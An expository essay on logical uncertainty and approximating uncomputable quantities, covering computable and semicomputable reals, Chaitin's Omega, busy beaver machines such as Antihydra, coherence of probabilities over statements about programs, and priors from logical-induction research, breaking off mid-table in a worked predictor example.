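# Approximating beliefs about programs and other uncomputable quantities

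## Numbers that a program can only approximate

Probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who assigns a probability to every statement, including statements about what a computer program will do. Logic fixes whether a given program will ever print a 7, but a reasoner who has not run the program still needs a probability for it. The literature calls this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. No program can compute some of these ideal probabilities. For some quantities, a program can return a fraction as close to the true value as anyone asks, with a guaranteed margin of error. For others, a program can return fractions that eventually get close, but nobody can tell when. The remaining quantities cannot be approximated even in this way. These differences affect what an agent can believe and decide. The subject draws on computable analysis, which studies what programs can do with real numbers,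 and on algorithmic information theory, formal epistemology and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and choose.

### The halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine with unlimited time and memory carries out step by step. On a given input, it either halts, meaning it stops after finitely many steps, or runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single program that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program halts on that input. No such program exists. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof in a few lines.

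Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. We can then write a program q that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p halts on its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops. When q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if H outputs that it does not, so H is wrong about q.

Hamkins and Nenu trace the self-referential argument for this result to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the problem's name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor the proof there, because Turing's machines run forever by design and his central theorem concerns the harder question of whether a machine prints infinitely many digits.

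Anyone who runs a halting program for long enough sees it halt. A program that returns to exactly the same internal state is also easy to detect, since it must then loop forever. But no general method can recognise every program that runs forever without repeating a state.

### Precision without equality

No program can finish writing out π, but many programs can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. Émile Borel used this idea to define computable numbers around 1912, before anyone had a precise notion of a program. He called a number computable if, given n, one can obtain a fraction that differs from it by at most 1/n. Avigad and Brattka quote him in their history of the field, *Computability and analysis* (2012), and add that he deliberately ignored how long the work would take. In the modern version, a real number r is computable if a single program, given any n, returns a fraction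 within 2^(-n) of r. This guarantee is called an error bound.

Turing showed that π is computable by using the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). The terms alternate in sign and shrink, so stopping after k terms leaves an error smaller than the next term, which is 4/(2k+1). Taking k = 2^(n+1) makes the error less than 2^(-n). For n = 10, this means adding 2,048 terms for an accuracy of about a thousandth. This is a very slow way to compute π, but the definition requires only a guaranteed error bound.

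A program can approximate x+y within 2^(-n) by approximating x and y within 2^(-n-1) each and adding the results, because the two errors total at most 2^(-n). The same precision is enough for the product of two probabilities, provided the program first replaces any approximation below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. All the factors then lie between 0 and 1, so the error in the product is at most the sum of the errors in the two approximations.

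A program that can approximate a number to any precision may still be unable to decide whether it equals 0. For a program p, let x_p be 2^(-t) if p halts at step t, and 0 if p never halts. (Any input can be written into the text of p.) To approximate x_p within 2^(-n), a program can run p for n steps, returning 2^(-t) if p halts at step t and 0 if it hasn't halted by then. The first answer is exact. The second is within 2^(-n), because x_p is either 0 or, if p halts later, at most 2^(-n-1). But deciding whether x_p equals 0 would mean deciding whether p halts, which no program can do for every p.

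One short program therefore approximates x_p for every p, with an error bound as good as the one for π. Yet no program can tell for every p whether x_p is 0, because x_p equals 0 exactly when p never halts, so such a program would solve the halting problem. For one fixed p, x_p is an ordinary fraction, and either a program that always prints "yes" or a program that always prints "no" gives the right answer about it.

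If a computable real x is greater than a fraction q, a program can confirm it. The program computes better and better approximations to x until one of them exceeds q by more than its error bound. If the nth approximation is within 2^(-n) of x, this happens by the time 2^(-n) is less than half the gap between x and q. A similar procedure confirms that x is less than q. If x equals q, the search never ends, and the approximations never show that it won't. In the 1950s H. Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide whether any two computable reals are equal, though a program can tell which is larger if they are guaranteed to differ. An agent faces the same problem when its two best actions have exactly the same expected value.

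A weaker comparison always finishes. Given two fractions a and b with a less than b, a program can correctly report either "x is greater than a" or "x is less than b". It approximates x to within less than half the distance from a to b and checks which side of the midpoint the approximation falls on. When x lies between a and b, both reports are true, and two correct programs for computing x may lead to different reports because they approximate it differently.

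### Why the representation matters

In 1936, Turing defined a number as computable if a machine can write down its digits. But digits are a poor way to pass numbers from one program to another. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of adding 0.222… to 0.777…. The sum looks like 0.999…, but the adding program has read only finitely many digits of each number. While every pair of digits so far adds to nine, the program cannot safely write even the first digit of the sum. If the next pair adds to ten or more, the carry travels all the way back and the sum begins 1.000…; if it adds to less than nine, the sum begins 0.999….

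Waiting does not solve this problem. The second number could come from a program that prints 7s while it simulates the adder. If the adder writes 0.9, the program switches to 8s, which forces a carry. If the adder writes 1.0, the program switches to 0s, which prevents a carry. The adder is wrong in both cases. Multiplying 0.333… by 3 raises the same difficulty, and *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) uses multiplication by 3 to illustrate that a different representation removes it.

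Turing soon published a correction that represents numbers by overlapping intervals, an idea he credited to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, so that later symbols can still move the value a little in either direction. Both definitions give the same set of computable numbers, but they differ in what a program can do with another program's output. A program can mechanically convert binary digits into fractions with an error bound, but it can't always convert the fractions back into digits. If the other program has returned 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 so far, its next fractions may be slightly above or below 1/2, and until it returns one that settles which, the first binary digit is undetermined.

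A similar gap separates two standard constructions of the real numbers. A Cauchy sequence represents a number by fractions that close in on it, and with an error bound attached, this is the definition of a computable real. A Dedekind cut represents a number by dividing all fractions into those below it and the rest. The two are interchangeable in classical mathematics. Constructive mathematics accepts an object only with a method for producing it, and the two are no longer interchangeable if the cut must come with a program that decides which side each fraction falls on.

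Every such cut yields a Cauchy sequence, because repeated bisection closes in on the number. The converse fails for x_p, because computing its cut would require deciding whether 0 lies below x_p, which is true exactly when p halts.

The conversion remains impossible even if the cut may put 0 on either side when the number is itself 0, as a signed version of the example shows. Let p be a program that returns "yes" or "no" if it halts, and assign it the number 2^(-t) if it returns "yes" at step t, −2^(-t) if it returns "no" at step t, and 0 if it never halts. A method for producing such cuts would give a program G that always answers and that agrees with p whenever p halts. But p could be a program that runs G on p's own text and returns the opposite answer. Since G always answers, this p halts and G disagrees with it, which is a contradiction.

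Every computable real still has a decidable cut. If the number is irrational, every fraction lies strictly above or below it, and a search can confirm which. If the number is a fraction, a programmer can write that fraction into the code. But no program can tell which method applies. Many constructive mathematicians avoid this problem by using a weaker cut, which consists of one list of the fractions below the number and another of the fractions above it, with the number itself on neither list. These weaker cuts are equivalent to Cauchy sequences with error bounds. Decidable cuts are also more restrictive when one program must handle infinitely many numbers. Andrzej Mostowski proved that fewer sequences of reals have uniformly decidable cuts than have uniformly computable decimals, and fewer have uniformly computable decimals than have computable Cauchy approximations.

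Computable analysis models computation on real numbers with the type-2 machine, which Lopez-Wild describes in detail in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. It is an ordinary machine with read-only input tapes, work tapes for calculations, and an output tape on which the head moves only to the right. An input tape holds an infinite code for a real number, such as a sequence of fractions with an error bound. The machine may run forever, writing an ever longer stretch of a code for the answer, and at any moment it has read only a finite part of its input. Lopez-Wild explains that the machine may not erase its output because the output so far would then give no certain information about the final result. The machine can add two numbers by combining their sequences term by term, but it cannot test whether a number is zero. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic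 Programs* (Huang, Morrisett and Spitters, 2018) compares the constant sequence 0, 0, 0, … with one that jumps between positive and negative powers of two as it shrinks. Both represent 0, but no finite part of either is enough to establish that.

### Four grades of approximation

A program that lists only the fractions below a number, and not those above it, gives no error bound, but this weaker kind of approximation is still useful. The table shows the four grades of approximation that matter most for beliefs. "Confirmed" means that a program eventually establishes the comparison between a fraction and the number for certain. "Guessed in the limit" means that a program's running answer eventually becomes right and stays right, with no signal that it has done so.

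| Grade of f | What a program supplies | When f is greater than q | When f is less than q | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | A fraction within 2^(-n) of f, for any n | Confirmed | Confirmed | Yes |
| Lower semicomputable | Fractions that rise towards f | Confirmed | Guessed in the limit | None promised |
| Upper semicomputable | Fractions that fall towards f | Guessed in the limit | Confirmed | None promised |
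| Limit computable | Guesses that converge to f and may move up and down | Guessed in the limit | Guessed in the limit | None promised |

A program can fully decide whether f is greater than q only if f is computable and f = q has been ruled out.

*Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) gives an example of a number that a program can approximate from below, but without an error bound. With all programs numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the number c is the sum of 2^(-e) over every program e that halts. Running all the programs in parallel and adding 2^(-e) whenever program e stops gives fractions that rise towards c. If a program could also bound the error, it could determine whether program e halts by waiting until the total was less than 2^(-e) below c. If e had not halted by then, it never would, because adding 2^(-e) would push the total past c. Computing an error bound for c would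 therefore solve the halting problem. Ernst Specker published a construction of this kind in 1949. The Solomonoff prior, the probability that a universal machine fed random bits produces output beginning with a given string, can also be approximated only from below.

A program can bound its error when it can approximate a number from both below and above. Hertling and Janicki (2026), in *Nearly Computable Numbers with Additional Properties*, note the standard fact that a real number is computable exactly when it and its negative are both lower semicomputable. The proof is to run the rising and falling sequences side by side until they are within 2^(-n) of each other. Subtracting one lower semicomputable number from another gives a weaker guarantee. The result is limit computable, and its approximations can move both up and down, but their total movement is finite. Hertling and Janicki are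 still studying finer distinctions in this area.

### Ranking questions about programs

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by the quantifiers needed to state them over a relation that a program can check. For example, "p halts" means that there is a step at which p stops. The single "there is" makes this a Σ1 problem, and a program can confirm any true instance by searching for that step. "p never halts" means that for all steps t, p is still running at t, which is a Π1 problem, and the same search refutes any false instance.

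Problems at the next level have two alternating quantifiers. "p prints infinitely many digits" means that for every n there is a step by which p has printed n digits, which makes it a Π2 problem. Its denial has the quantifiers in the opposite order and is Σ2. Hamkins and Nenu imagine a program that prints one digit for each pair of primes that differ by 2. This program prints infinitely many digits exactly if the twin prime conjecture, which is still open, is true. They also show that every Π2 problem can be translated into the problem of whether a program prints infinitely many digits, so that problem is strictly harder than the halting problem.

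Problems that are both Σ2 and Π2 form the class Δ2. By Shoenfield's limit lemma, which *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (2026) takes as background, these are exactly the problems for which a program can make guesses that settle on the right answer for every input. Halting is in Δ2 because a program can guess "no" and change its guess to "yes" if p stops. The problem of whether p prints infinitely many digits is not in Δ2. If a program's guesses always settled on the right answer to this problem, we could write a p that computes the guesses about itself, prints another digit whenever the current guess is "finitely many", and prints nothing whenever it is "infinitely many". Whichever answer the guesses about p settled on would then be wrong.

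This also affects ties, which the table leaves out. Let y_p be 2^(-d), where d is the number of digits p ever prints, or 0 if p prints infinitely many. If p has printed k digits so far, 2^(-k) is an upper bound that falls towards y_p as p runs, so y_p is upper semicomputable. But y_p is greater than 0 exactly when p prints only finitely many digits, and no program's guesses about that eventually settle on the right answer for every p. Whether x_p equals 0 was also undecidable, but guessing "equal" until p halts did eventually settle on the right answer.

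Definitions vary slightly between papers. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which is about an idealised learning agent, grades a function f by how hard it is to tell whether f(x) is greater than q, given x and q. It calls f "computable" only if a program can always decide this. By that definition x_p, as a function of p, is not computable, because a program can confirm that x_p is greater than 0 when this is true but cannot always rule it out when it is false. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the word "computable" as ambiguous and calls a function with an error bound "estimable". This weaker requirement, an error bound without decidable comparisons, is the useful one for beliefs, because an agent can often do without exact equality but rarely without knowing how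 far off it might be.

### A belief as a program

A belief can then be a program φ that takes a statement s and a precision n and returns a fraction φ(s, n) within 2^(-n) of the agent's probability for s. Lopez-Wild models an agent's beliefs by such a computable probability function, on the grounds that no real reasoner, whatever its speed or memory, computes more than a Turing machine does. The returned fractions need not obey the probability laws exactly. The agent's probabilities for s and not-s sum to 1, but φ(s, n) and φ(not-s, n) may sum to anything within 2^(-n+1) of 1. Running φ at increasing precision will eventually confirm that the agent's probability for s exceeds 0.9 if it does, but may never establish that the probability is exactly 0.9, even when it is.

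A lower semicomputable or limit computable belief can also be represented by a program that takes a statement and a number n, but n then measures only how long the program has run. The fractions it returns converge to the belief's value as n grows, but the agent may see the same fraction for every n up to a million and still have no bound on the error.

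## The probability that a program halts

"The probability that a program halts" can mean two things. The first is the chance that a program built by flipping a coin for each bit will halt. On a given machine, this is a single number that a program can approximate only from below. The second is how confident a reasoner should be that one particular program halts. That program either halts or doesn't, and the right confidence depends on what the reasoner knows about it.

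### Chaitin's Ω

Gregory Chaitin defined the halting probability Ω for machines whose programs are prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. The machine reads coin flips one at a time until they form a complete program, then runs it. A particular program p comes up with probability 2^(-|p|), where |p| is its length in bits, so the probability that the machine halts is

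Ω = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over every program p that halts.

The prefix-free condition keeps this sum from exceeding 1. Without it, the programs of each length could add as much as 1, so the total could be infinite.

Suppose a toy machine has only six programs: 00, 01, 100, 101, 110 and 111. We run them all in parallel and add 2^(-|p|) whenever a program p halts.

| Step | Program that halts | Running total | In binary |
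|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 00 | 1/4 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 101 | 3/8 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 110 | 1/2 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 01 | 3/4 | 0.110 |

The other two programs run forever, so Ω is 3/4 for this machine. Anyone who stops watching at step 9 estimates Ω as 1/2 and has no sign that another program will halt at step 50.

A universal machine, which can run the programs of every other machine, has infinitely many programs, so the approximation has to keep starting new ones. The total still rises towards Ω, which makes Ω lower semicomputable, but the total's binary digits can switch between 0 and 1, as all three did at step 9. Calude, Dinneen and Shu point out in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* (2002) that the kth digit may have to change as many as 2^k times before anyone can be sure it has settled. Only an initial run of 1s is certain not to change, because the total never falls and never exceeds 1. *An Invitation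 to Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the first seven bits of Ω for an early version of Chaitin's machine, and all seven are 1s.

Anyone who knew the first n bits of Ω could determine which programs of at most n bits halt. Let w be the number given by those bits. Ω is irrational, so it lies strictly between w and w + 2^(-n). Suppose we run all programs in parallel, adding 2^(-k) to a total whenever a program of k bits halts, until the total reaches w. If a program of at most n bits were still running at that point and halted later, it would add at least 2^(-n) and take the total past Ω. The total can't exceed Ω, so the program never halts.

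No computable error bound exists for Ω, because it would solve the halting problem, as would one for the number c in the previous section. Ω stores the answers to the halting problem more compactly than c does. The eth bit of c records whether program e halts, so n bits cover n programs, while the first n bits of Ω determine whether exponentially many programs halt. No single bit of Ω corresponds to a particular program. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) explains that the information lies in the initial segments, and that someone who knew only the even-numbered bits could recover little of use from them.

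Ω is also random, in the sense that no program much shorter than n bits can output the first n bits of Ω. Chaitin used this to show that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can determine only finitely many bits of Ω, assuming that ZFC proves no false statements of arithmetic.

### The first 64 bits

Calude, Dinneen and Shu found the first 64 bits of Ω for a register machine adapted from one of Chaitin's. The machine has eleven kinds of instruction. A program is a list of instructions written in 7-bit characters and ending with a halt instruction, followed by its data, if any.

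They generated every candidate program of up to 84 bits, ran each for up to 100 steps, and proved that each one still running would never halt. 3,199,833 programs halted. The 100-step limit was enough because short programs on this machine can't do much. The shortest program they knew of that halts after more than 100 steps has 399 bits.

Knowing which programs of up to 84 bits halt is not enough to determine any bit of Ω, because a great many longer programs could also halt and cause a carry. Calude and colleagues counted the ways of extending unfinished programs and showed that all the longer programs together add less than 2^(-68) to Ω. A carry from the 68th bit could change bits as far back as the 65th, so they obtained 64 exact bits.

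Their counts give an Ω of about 0.007875 for this machine. The shortest program, a single halt instruction, contributes almost all of that (0.0078125). Ω is small mainly because few random bit strings form a valid program.

This result is consistent with the absence of a computable error bound, because people can prove a bound for one machine and one precision without having a program that supplies bounds for every precision. The hard part is proving that the remaining programs never halt, which is why Calude and colleagues call their method "essentially non-scalable".

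The value of Ω also depends as much on the machine as on programs in general. Every random, lower semicomputable number between 0 and 1 is the Ω of some universal machine. For each of these numbers, there is even such a machine for which ZFC cannot determine any bits of Ω beyond an initial run of 1s.

### One given program

For a particular program p, a trivial scheme converges to the truth about whether p halts. It runs p and assigns probability 0 to "p halts" until p halts, and probability 1 from then on.

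But the scheme gives the same 0 to a program that will halt on the next step and to one that will run forever, so it is no help to someone deciding whether to bet on p. Many other schemes converge too. One could assign 0.99 for the first billion steps and 0 after that, switching to 1 if p halts. Convergence therefore puts no limit on how bad a probability can be at any particular time. (The theorems on halting for logical induction, which the next section describes, demand more.)

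A more useful probability would account for how long p has been running. A reasoner who knows only p's length could treat p as a random program of that length. If a fraction h of such programs eventually halt, and a fraction s have halted by step t, then the probability that p halts, given that it is still running after step t, is (h − s)/(1 − s).

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, work through a machine with eight 3-bit programs, six of which halt. A program chosen at random halts with probability 3/4. By step 5, two programs have halted, and four of the other six will halt later, so a program still running will halt with probability 2/3. This probability falls to 1/2 by step 14 and to 0 by step 16, when all six have halted. The calculation requires knowing in advance that six of the programs halt. For a universal machine, a program can count how many programs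 of a given length halt within t steps by running them all for t steps, but it cannot compute how many ever halt.

### How often programs halt late

The fraction h is hard even to estimate. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) studies it for optimal machines, on which the shortest program for any string is at most a constant number of bits longer than on any other machine. The programs need not be prefix-free. The fraction of programs of at most n bits that halt does not converge as n grows. Any computable sequence of estimates of this fraction is wrong by more than some fixed amount for every large enough n.

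The proof uses H, the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Given n and H, we can run all these programs until H of them have halted, list their outputs, and print a string that is not on the list. No program of at most n bits outputs that string, so H must contain almost n bits of information. If a computable guess at the fraction of these programs that halt were accurate to within 2^(-d), we could work out about d of those bits without being given them. This is impossible once d is large, so computable guesses can't keep improving.

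Waiting longer helps, but nobody can compute how long to wait. Let BB(n) be the longest time that any halting program of at most n bits runs. This "busy beaver" function eventually exceeds every computable function. If a program could compute an upper bound on BB(n), we could decide whether any program of at most n bits halts by running it for that long.

Bienvenu and colleagues use BB to measure how many programs halt late. The fraction of all programs that are still running but will eventually halt takes at least roughly BB(k) steps to fall to about 2^(-k), with a correction to k that grows only logarithmically. After BB(n/2) steps, about 2^(n/2) such programs remain, to within a constant factor. For n = 100, that is around 2^50 out of 2^101 programs. A program that has run for that long will very probably never halt, but the reasoner cannot compute when that point has come.

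More sophisticated methods than waiting for a program to halt face a similar limit. For each optimal machine, there is a fixed positive fraction such that every algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer on at least that fraction of programs, for infinitely many lengths n.

Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times. For any k, they compute a time T beyond which less than 2^(-k) of that distribution remains, and conclude that a program still running at T has a probability of less than 2^(-k) of ever halting. In their main example, T is only k plus a constant. The same bound would apply to a program that counts to a million and stops. If the bound described the actual fraction of programs that halt late, it would contradict the result that waiting takes roughly BB(k) steps. The low probability comes from the assumed distribution,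 and Calude and Stay themselves call the choice of distribution "paramount".

They also prove a result that does not need this assumption. If an N-bit program halts at step t, a slightly longer program can output t by running the first one and counting its steps. So t has a description not much longer than N bits. Most numbers far above 2^(2N) have no description that short, so a program that runs past this point can halt only at increasingly rare times. But this is weak evidence that it won't halt, because it needs only one of those times to halt. The threshold is also too large to reach in practice. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a program of 3,484 bits can search for a counterexample. The threshold for that program is more than 2^6,968 steps.

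All these statistics depend on the machine. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end. Most of these machines soon fall off the end, so a program can decide halting for a share of them that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. Bienvenu and colleagues say the corresponding question is open for tapes that are infinite in both directions. The running time of a single program also depends partly on the choice of machine. Calude and Stay describe a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, and another that makes every program take enormously longer.

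### Busy beavers with five and six states

A reasoner who studies what a program does can often say much more than these statistics allow. Some of the best examples come from the busy beaver problem, which is to find S(n), the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when started on a blank tape.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that S(5) = 47,176,870, so a five-state machine that is still running after that many steps will never halt. Their proof, which has been checked with the proof assistant Coq, enumerates 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one halts.

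The five-state champion also shows how a probabilistic argument can mislead. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* describes it simply. The machine starts with x = 0 and at each check divides x by 3. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3; if it is 1, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3; if it is 2, it halts. If remainders behaved like random draws, the machine would have a one-in-three chance of halting at each check, and its chance of surviving fourteen checks would be about 1 in 290. It halts at the fifteenth. This is less surprising because the champion is by definition the longest-running of a very large number of machines.

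The six-state value is still unknown, and a machine called Antihydra is one of the obstacles. It follows this rule:

1. Start with x = 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If x is even, add 2 to the counter and replace x with 3x/2. If x is odd, subtract 1 from the counter and replace x with (3x − 1)/2.
3. Halt if the counter reaches −1. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Antihydra halts only if x has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even. The values of x begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and the counter is 9 when x reaches 90.

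Neither formula seems to favour odd or even results, so the counter looks like a random walk that moves up 2 or down 1 with equal probability. Let r be the probability that the walk ever gets one below its current position. Half the time, it does this on the first step. The other half, it moves up 2 and must then come down 3, which has probability r^3. So r = 1/2 + r^3/2, whose non-negative solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The walk rises by half a unit per step on average, which rules out 1. To reach −1 from a position a, it must come down a + 1 units, which has probability r^(a+1).

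Under this model, the probability of halting is 62% at the start and 0.8% once the counter reaches 9. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* records a simulation of 2^38 applications of the rule, after which the counter was above 2^37. From there, the probability of ever reaching −1 is less than about 2.9 × 10^(-28,723,042,565). The random-walk model predicts a counter of around 2^37 after that many steps, so the simulation also supports the model.

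The number of steps alone would be much weaker evidence that a machine never halts, because some six-state machines halt extremely late. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), the latest six-state champion involves numbers too large to write out in standard notation.

None of this proves that Antihydra runs forever. The tiny probability describes a typical random walk, but this sequence is deterministic, since each value of x determines the next. Someone would have to show that the sequence keeps behaving like a typical random walk, and the first 2^38 values can't establish that about later ones. A reasoner who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that some hidden pattern eventually brings the counter down should give halting a probability of about one in a billion, because the random walk's much smaller probability adds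 almost nothing to it.

Mathematicians have proved little about this kind of sequence. The unproven Collatz conjecture is that, from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd x with 3x + 1 eventually leads to 1. Brubaker stresses that a proof would not automatically settle whether Antihydra halts. A closer comparison is the same rule with 5x + 1 in place of 3x + 1. The sequence starting from 7 then seems to grow forever, but nobody has proved that it does, or that any other sequence under this rule does.

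BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists the six-state problem as unsolved. Busy beaver researchers call machines like Antihydra "cryptids" and use John Conway's word "probviously" for conclusions based on this kind of probabilistic argument. By February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki contributors had classified all but one of the known six-state cryptids as probviously halting or probviously non-halting.

### How much is noise?

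The evidence about Antihydra comes from the counter's upward drift. Whether each x is odd or even looks like noise, which an observer can record but not compress. Vanessa Kosoy, an agent foundations researcher, asked how much of what we can learn about computations is noise in this sense. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can predict the result of every computation, so there are always new facts to learn, but those facts could be essentially random.

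Kosoy made the question precise by asking whether one fixed algorithm with access to an infinite sequence of random bits could determine the result of every computation. The bits of Ω are such a sequence, since they are random and the first n of them determine which programs of at most n bits halt. But the algorithm needs the correct bits. If it is given the bits of a number larger than Ω, the running total never reaches that number and the algorithm waits forever.

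Kosoy found this answer unsatisfying because real agents have limited time and memory. She asked the same question about an algorithm with such limits, using bits that only need to look random to other algorithms with similar limits. She left that version unanswered and later suggested it may need a different formulation.

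## Probabilities for statements about programs

Running a program p can refute the statement "p never halts" but never confirm it. The statement "p halts on every input" is harder still. It has two alternating quantifiers (for every input, there is a step at which p stops), so no finite number of runs can confirm or refute it. A reasoner can still assign probabilities to such statements, and probability theory requires those probabilities to be consistent with one another.

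### What coherence requires

Coherence is relative to a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A coherent assignment P gives probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one. If the axioms prove that s and t can't both be true, then P(s or t) = P(s) + P(t). If s provably implies t, then t must be at least as probable as s. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the ways of making every statement true or false consistently with the axioms.

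Coherence rules out uncertainty about calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, because any implication with a true conclusion is true, and the axioms can prove this implication by computing the digit. A coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, which means already believing everything that follows from one's axioms. Only statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

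The usual defence of coherence is that an incoherent reasoner will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookie who has computed the digit can win money by betting on it against anyone who has not. Avoiding every such loss would require knowing every logical fact that any bookie might know.

No program can compute a coherent P with an error bound. Suppose one could, and let p be any program that might return "yes" or "no". If p returns an answer, the axioms prove that it does, so P("p returns yes") is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". A program could approximate this probability within 1/4 and answer "yes" if the result exceeds 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would always answer and would agree with p whenever p answers. The argument about Dedekind cuts in the first section showed that no such program exists. A coherent P can therefore be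 limit computable at best.

### A true statement with probability zero

It seems reasonable that if a program p never halts, someone who watches it run for longer and longer should become surer of this, and their probability for "p never halts" should converge to 1. At a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the theory of AI alignment, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that this requirement has a drawback. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the requirement and some plausible coherence properties together force the limiting probabilities of some short true statements with two alternating quantifiers to be arbitrarily low.

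One version of the result reaches a probability of exactly 0. Suppose a program computes fractions P_1(s), P_2(s), … that converge to a limit P(s) for every statement s. Suppose also that:

1. P(s) = 1 for every true statement s of the form "p never halts on input k".
2. P(s) + P(t) is at most 1 whenever s and t contradict each other.

Then some program p halts on every input, although P("p halts on every input") = 0.

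To prove this, let S be the statement "p halts on every input", where p works as follows. On input k, p computes P_k(S), P_(k+1)(S) and so on, and halts when it finds a value below 2^(-k). (A program can refer to its own text in this way.)

Suppose S is false, so that p never halts on some input k. By the first condition, "p never halts on input k" has probability 1. This statement contradicts S, so P(S) is 0. But then the approximations to P(S) eventually fall below 2^(-k), so p halts on k, which is a contradiction. So S must be true. This means that for every k, some approximation from the kth onwards is below 2^(-k). Since the approximations converge to P(S), P(S) is 0.

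The second condition is only a small part of coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the requirements cannot all be satisfied if full coherence is required, and a similar argument can show this. Let q be a program that keeps a running answer, "yes" or "no", and let Q be the statement "q's answer settles on yes". Whenever P_n(Q) rises above 2/3, q switches to "no", and whenever it falls below 1/3, q switches to "yes". The approximations converge, so q switches only finitely often and its answer settles. If it settles on "yes" at step m, then "q never switches after step m" is true and can be written as a statement that a program never halts, so it has probability 1. Coherence then gives Q probability 1 as well, which makes q switch to "no", a contradiction. If the answer settles on "no", Q has probability 0, which makes q switch to "yes", again a contradiction.

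If a program can approximate a coherent belief, that belief must give some true statements of the form "p never halts" a probability below 1, however long the program runs.

### Two priors over sentences

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther kept the requirement about universal statements but gave up approximability. Their prior assigns probability 1 to a universal statement given all its instances, and avoids probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic leaves open. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the prior as desirable, but no program's guesses converge to it, so an agent cannot use it even in the weak sense in which it can use a limit computable belief.

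Demski made the opposite choice in a prior from 2012, which Scott Garrabrant discusses in the post series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The prior builds a random theory by drawing one sentence at a time, with shorter sentences more likely. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences kept so far, and discards the rest. The probability of a sentence s is the chance that s ends up in the theory.

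A program can approximate this chance by treating a set of sentences as consistent until it finds a contradiction. It will sometimes keep a sentence it should have discarded, but any contradiction has a finite proof, so the program eventually corrects the mistake. Its estimates may move up and down, but they converge.

This construction also leaves true universal statements uncertain when the axioms cannot prove them. Suppose a program p never halts but the axioms cannot prove this. Then "p halts" is false but consistent with the axioms, so the process keeps it if it is drawn first. This happens with positive probability, so "p never halts" gets a probability below 1.

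The drawback of Demski's prior is more acceptable, because it only leaves some doubt about statements that the axioms cannot prove, while the other prior gives an agent nothing to compute. But convergence is a weak guarantee, since assigning probability 0 to "p halts" until p halts also meets it.

### A predictor that misses 1/3

Garrabrant built an example in which a natural predictor goes wrong before the answers are known. Let f(1), f(2), … be bits such that computing f(n) takes about 2^n steps, and no faster method predicts f(n) better than a coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/3. From these, define another sequence E:

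- Each even-numbered bit of E is the corresponding bit of f, so E(1000) = f(1000).
- Each odd-numbered bit combines two bits of f. E(2k+1) is 1 if exactly one of f(2k+1) and f(10^k) is 1, and 0 otherwise. With k = 3, E(7) is 1 if exactly one of f(7) and f(1000) is 1.

The predictor must give a probability for the nth bit of E within about n^2 steps. It starts by giving more weight to shorter probabilistic programs, then shifts weight towards programs likely to have produced the bits it has been able to check. This resembles Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences.

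A program predicting bit 7 has 49 steps, too few to compute f(7), which takes 128. It should treat f(7) and f(1000) as independent random bits and assign probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 to E(7) being 1. A program predicting bit 1000 has a million steps, enough to compute f(7) but far too few to compute f(1000), so it should assign probability 1/3 to E(1000) being 1.

Now compare two programs. Program A outputs 1 with probability 4/9 at bit 7 and, independently, with probability 1/3 at bit 1000. Program B does the same at bit 7, but at bit 1000 it computes f(7) and outputs whatever would make its earlier guess correct. These are their chances of getting both bits right:

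| f(7) | f(1000) | E(7) | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10/27 | 15/27 |
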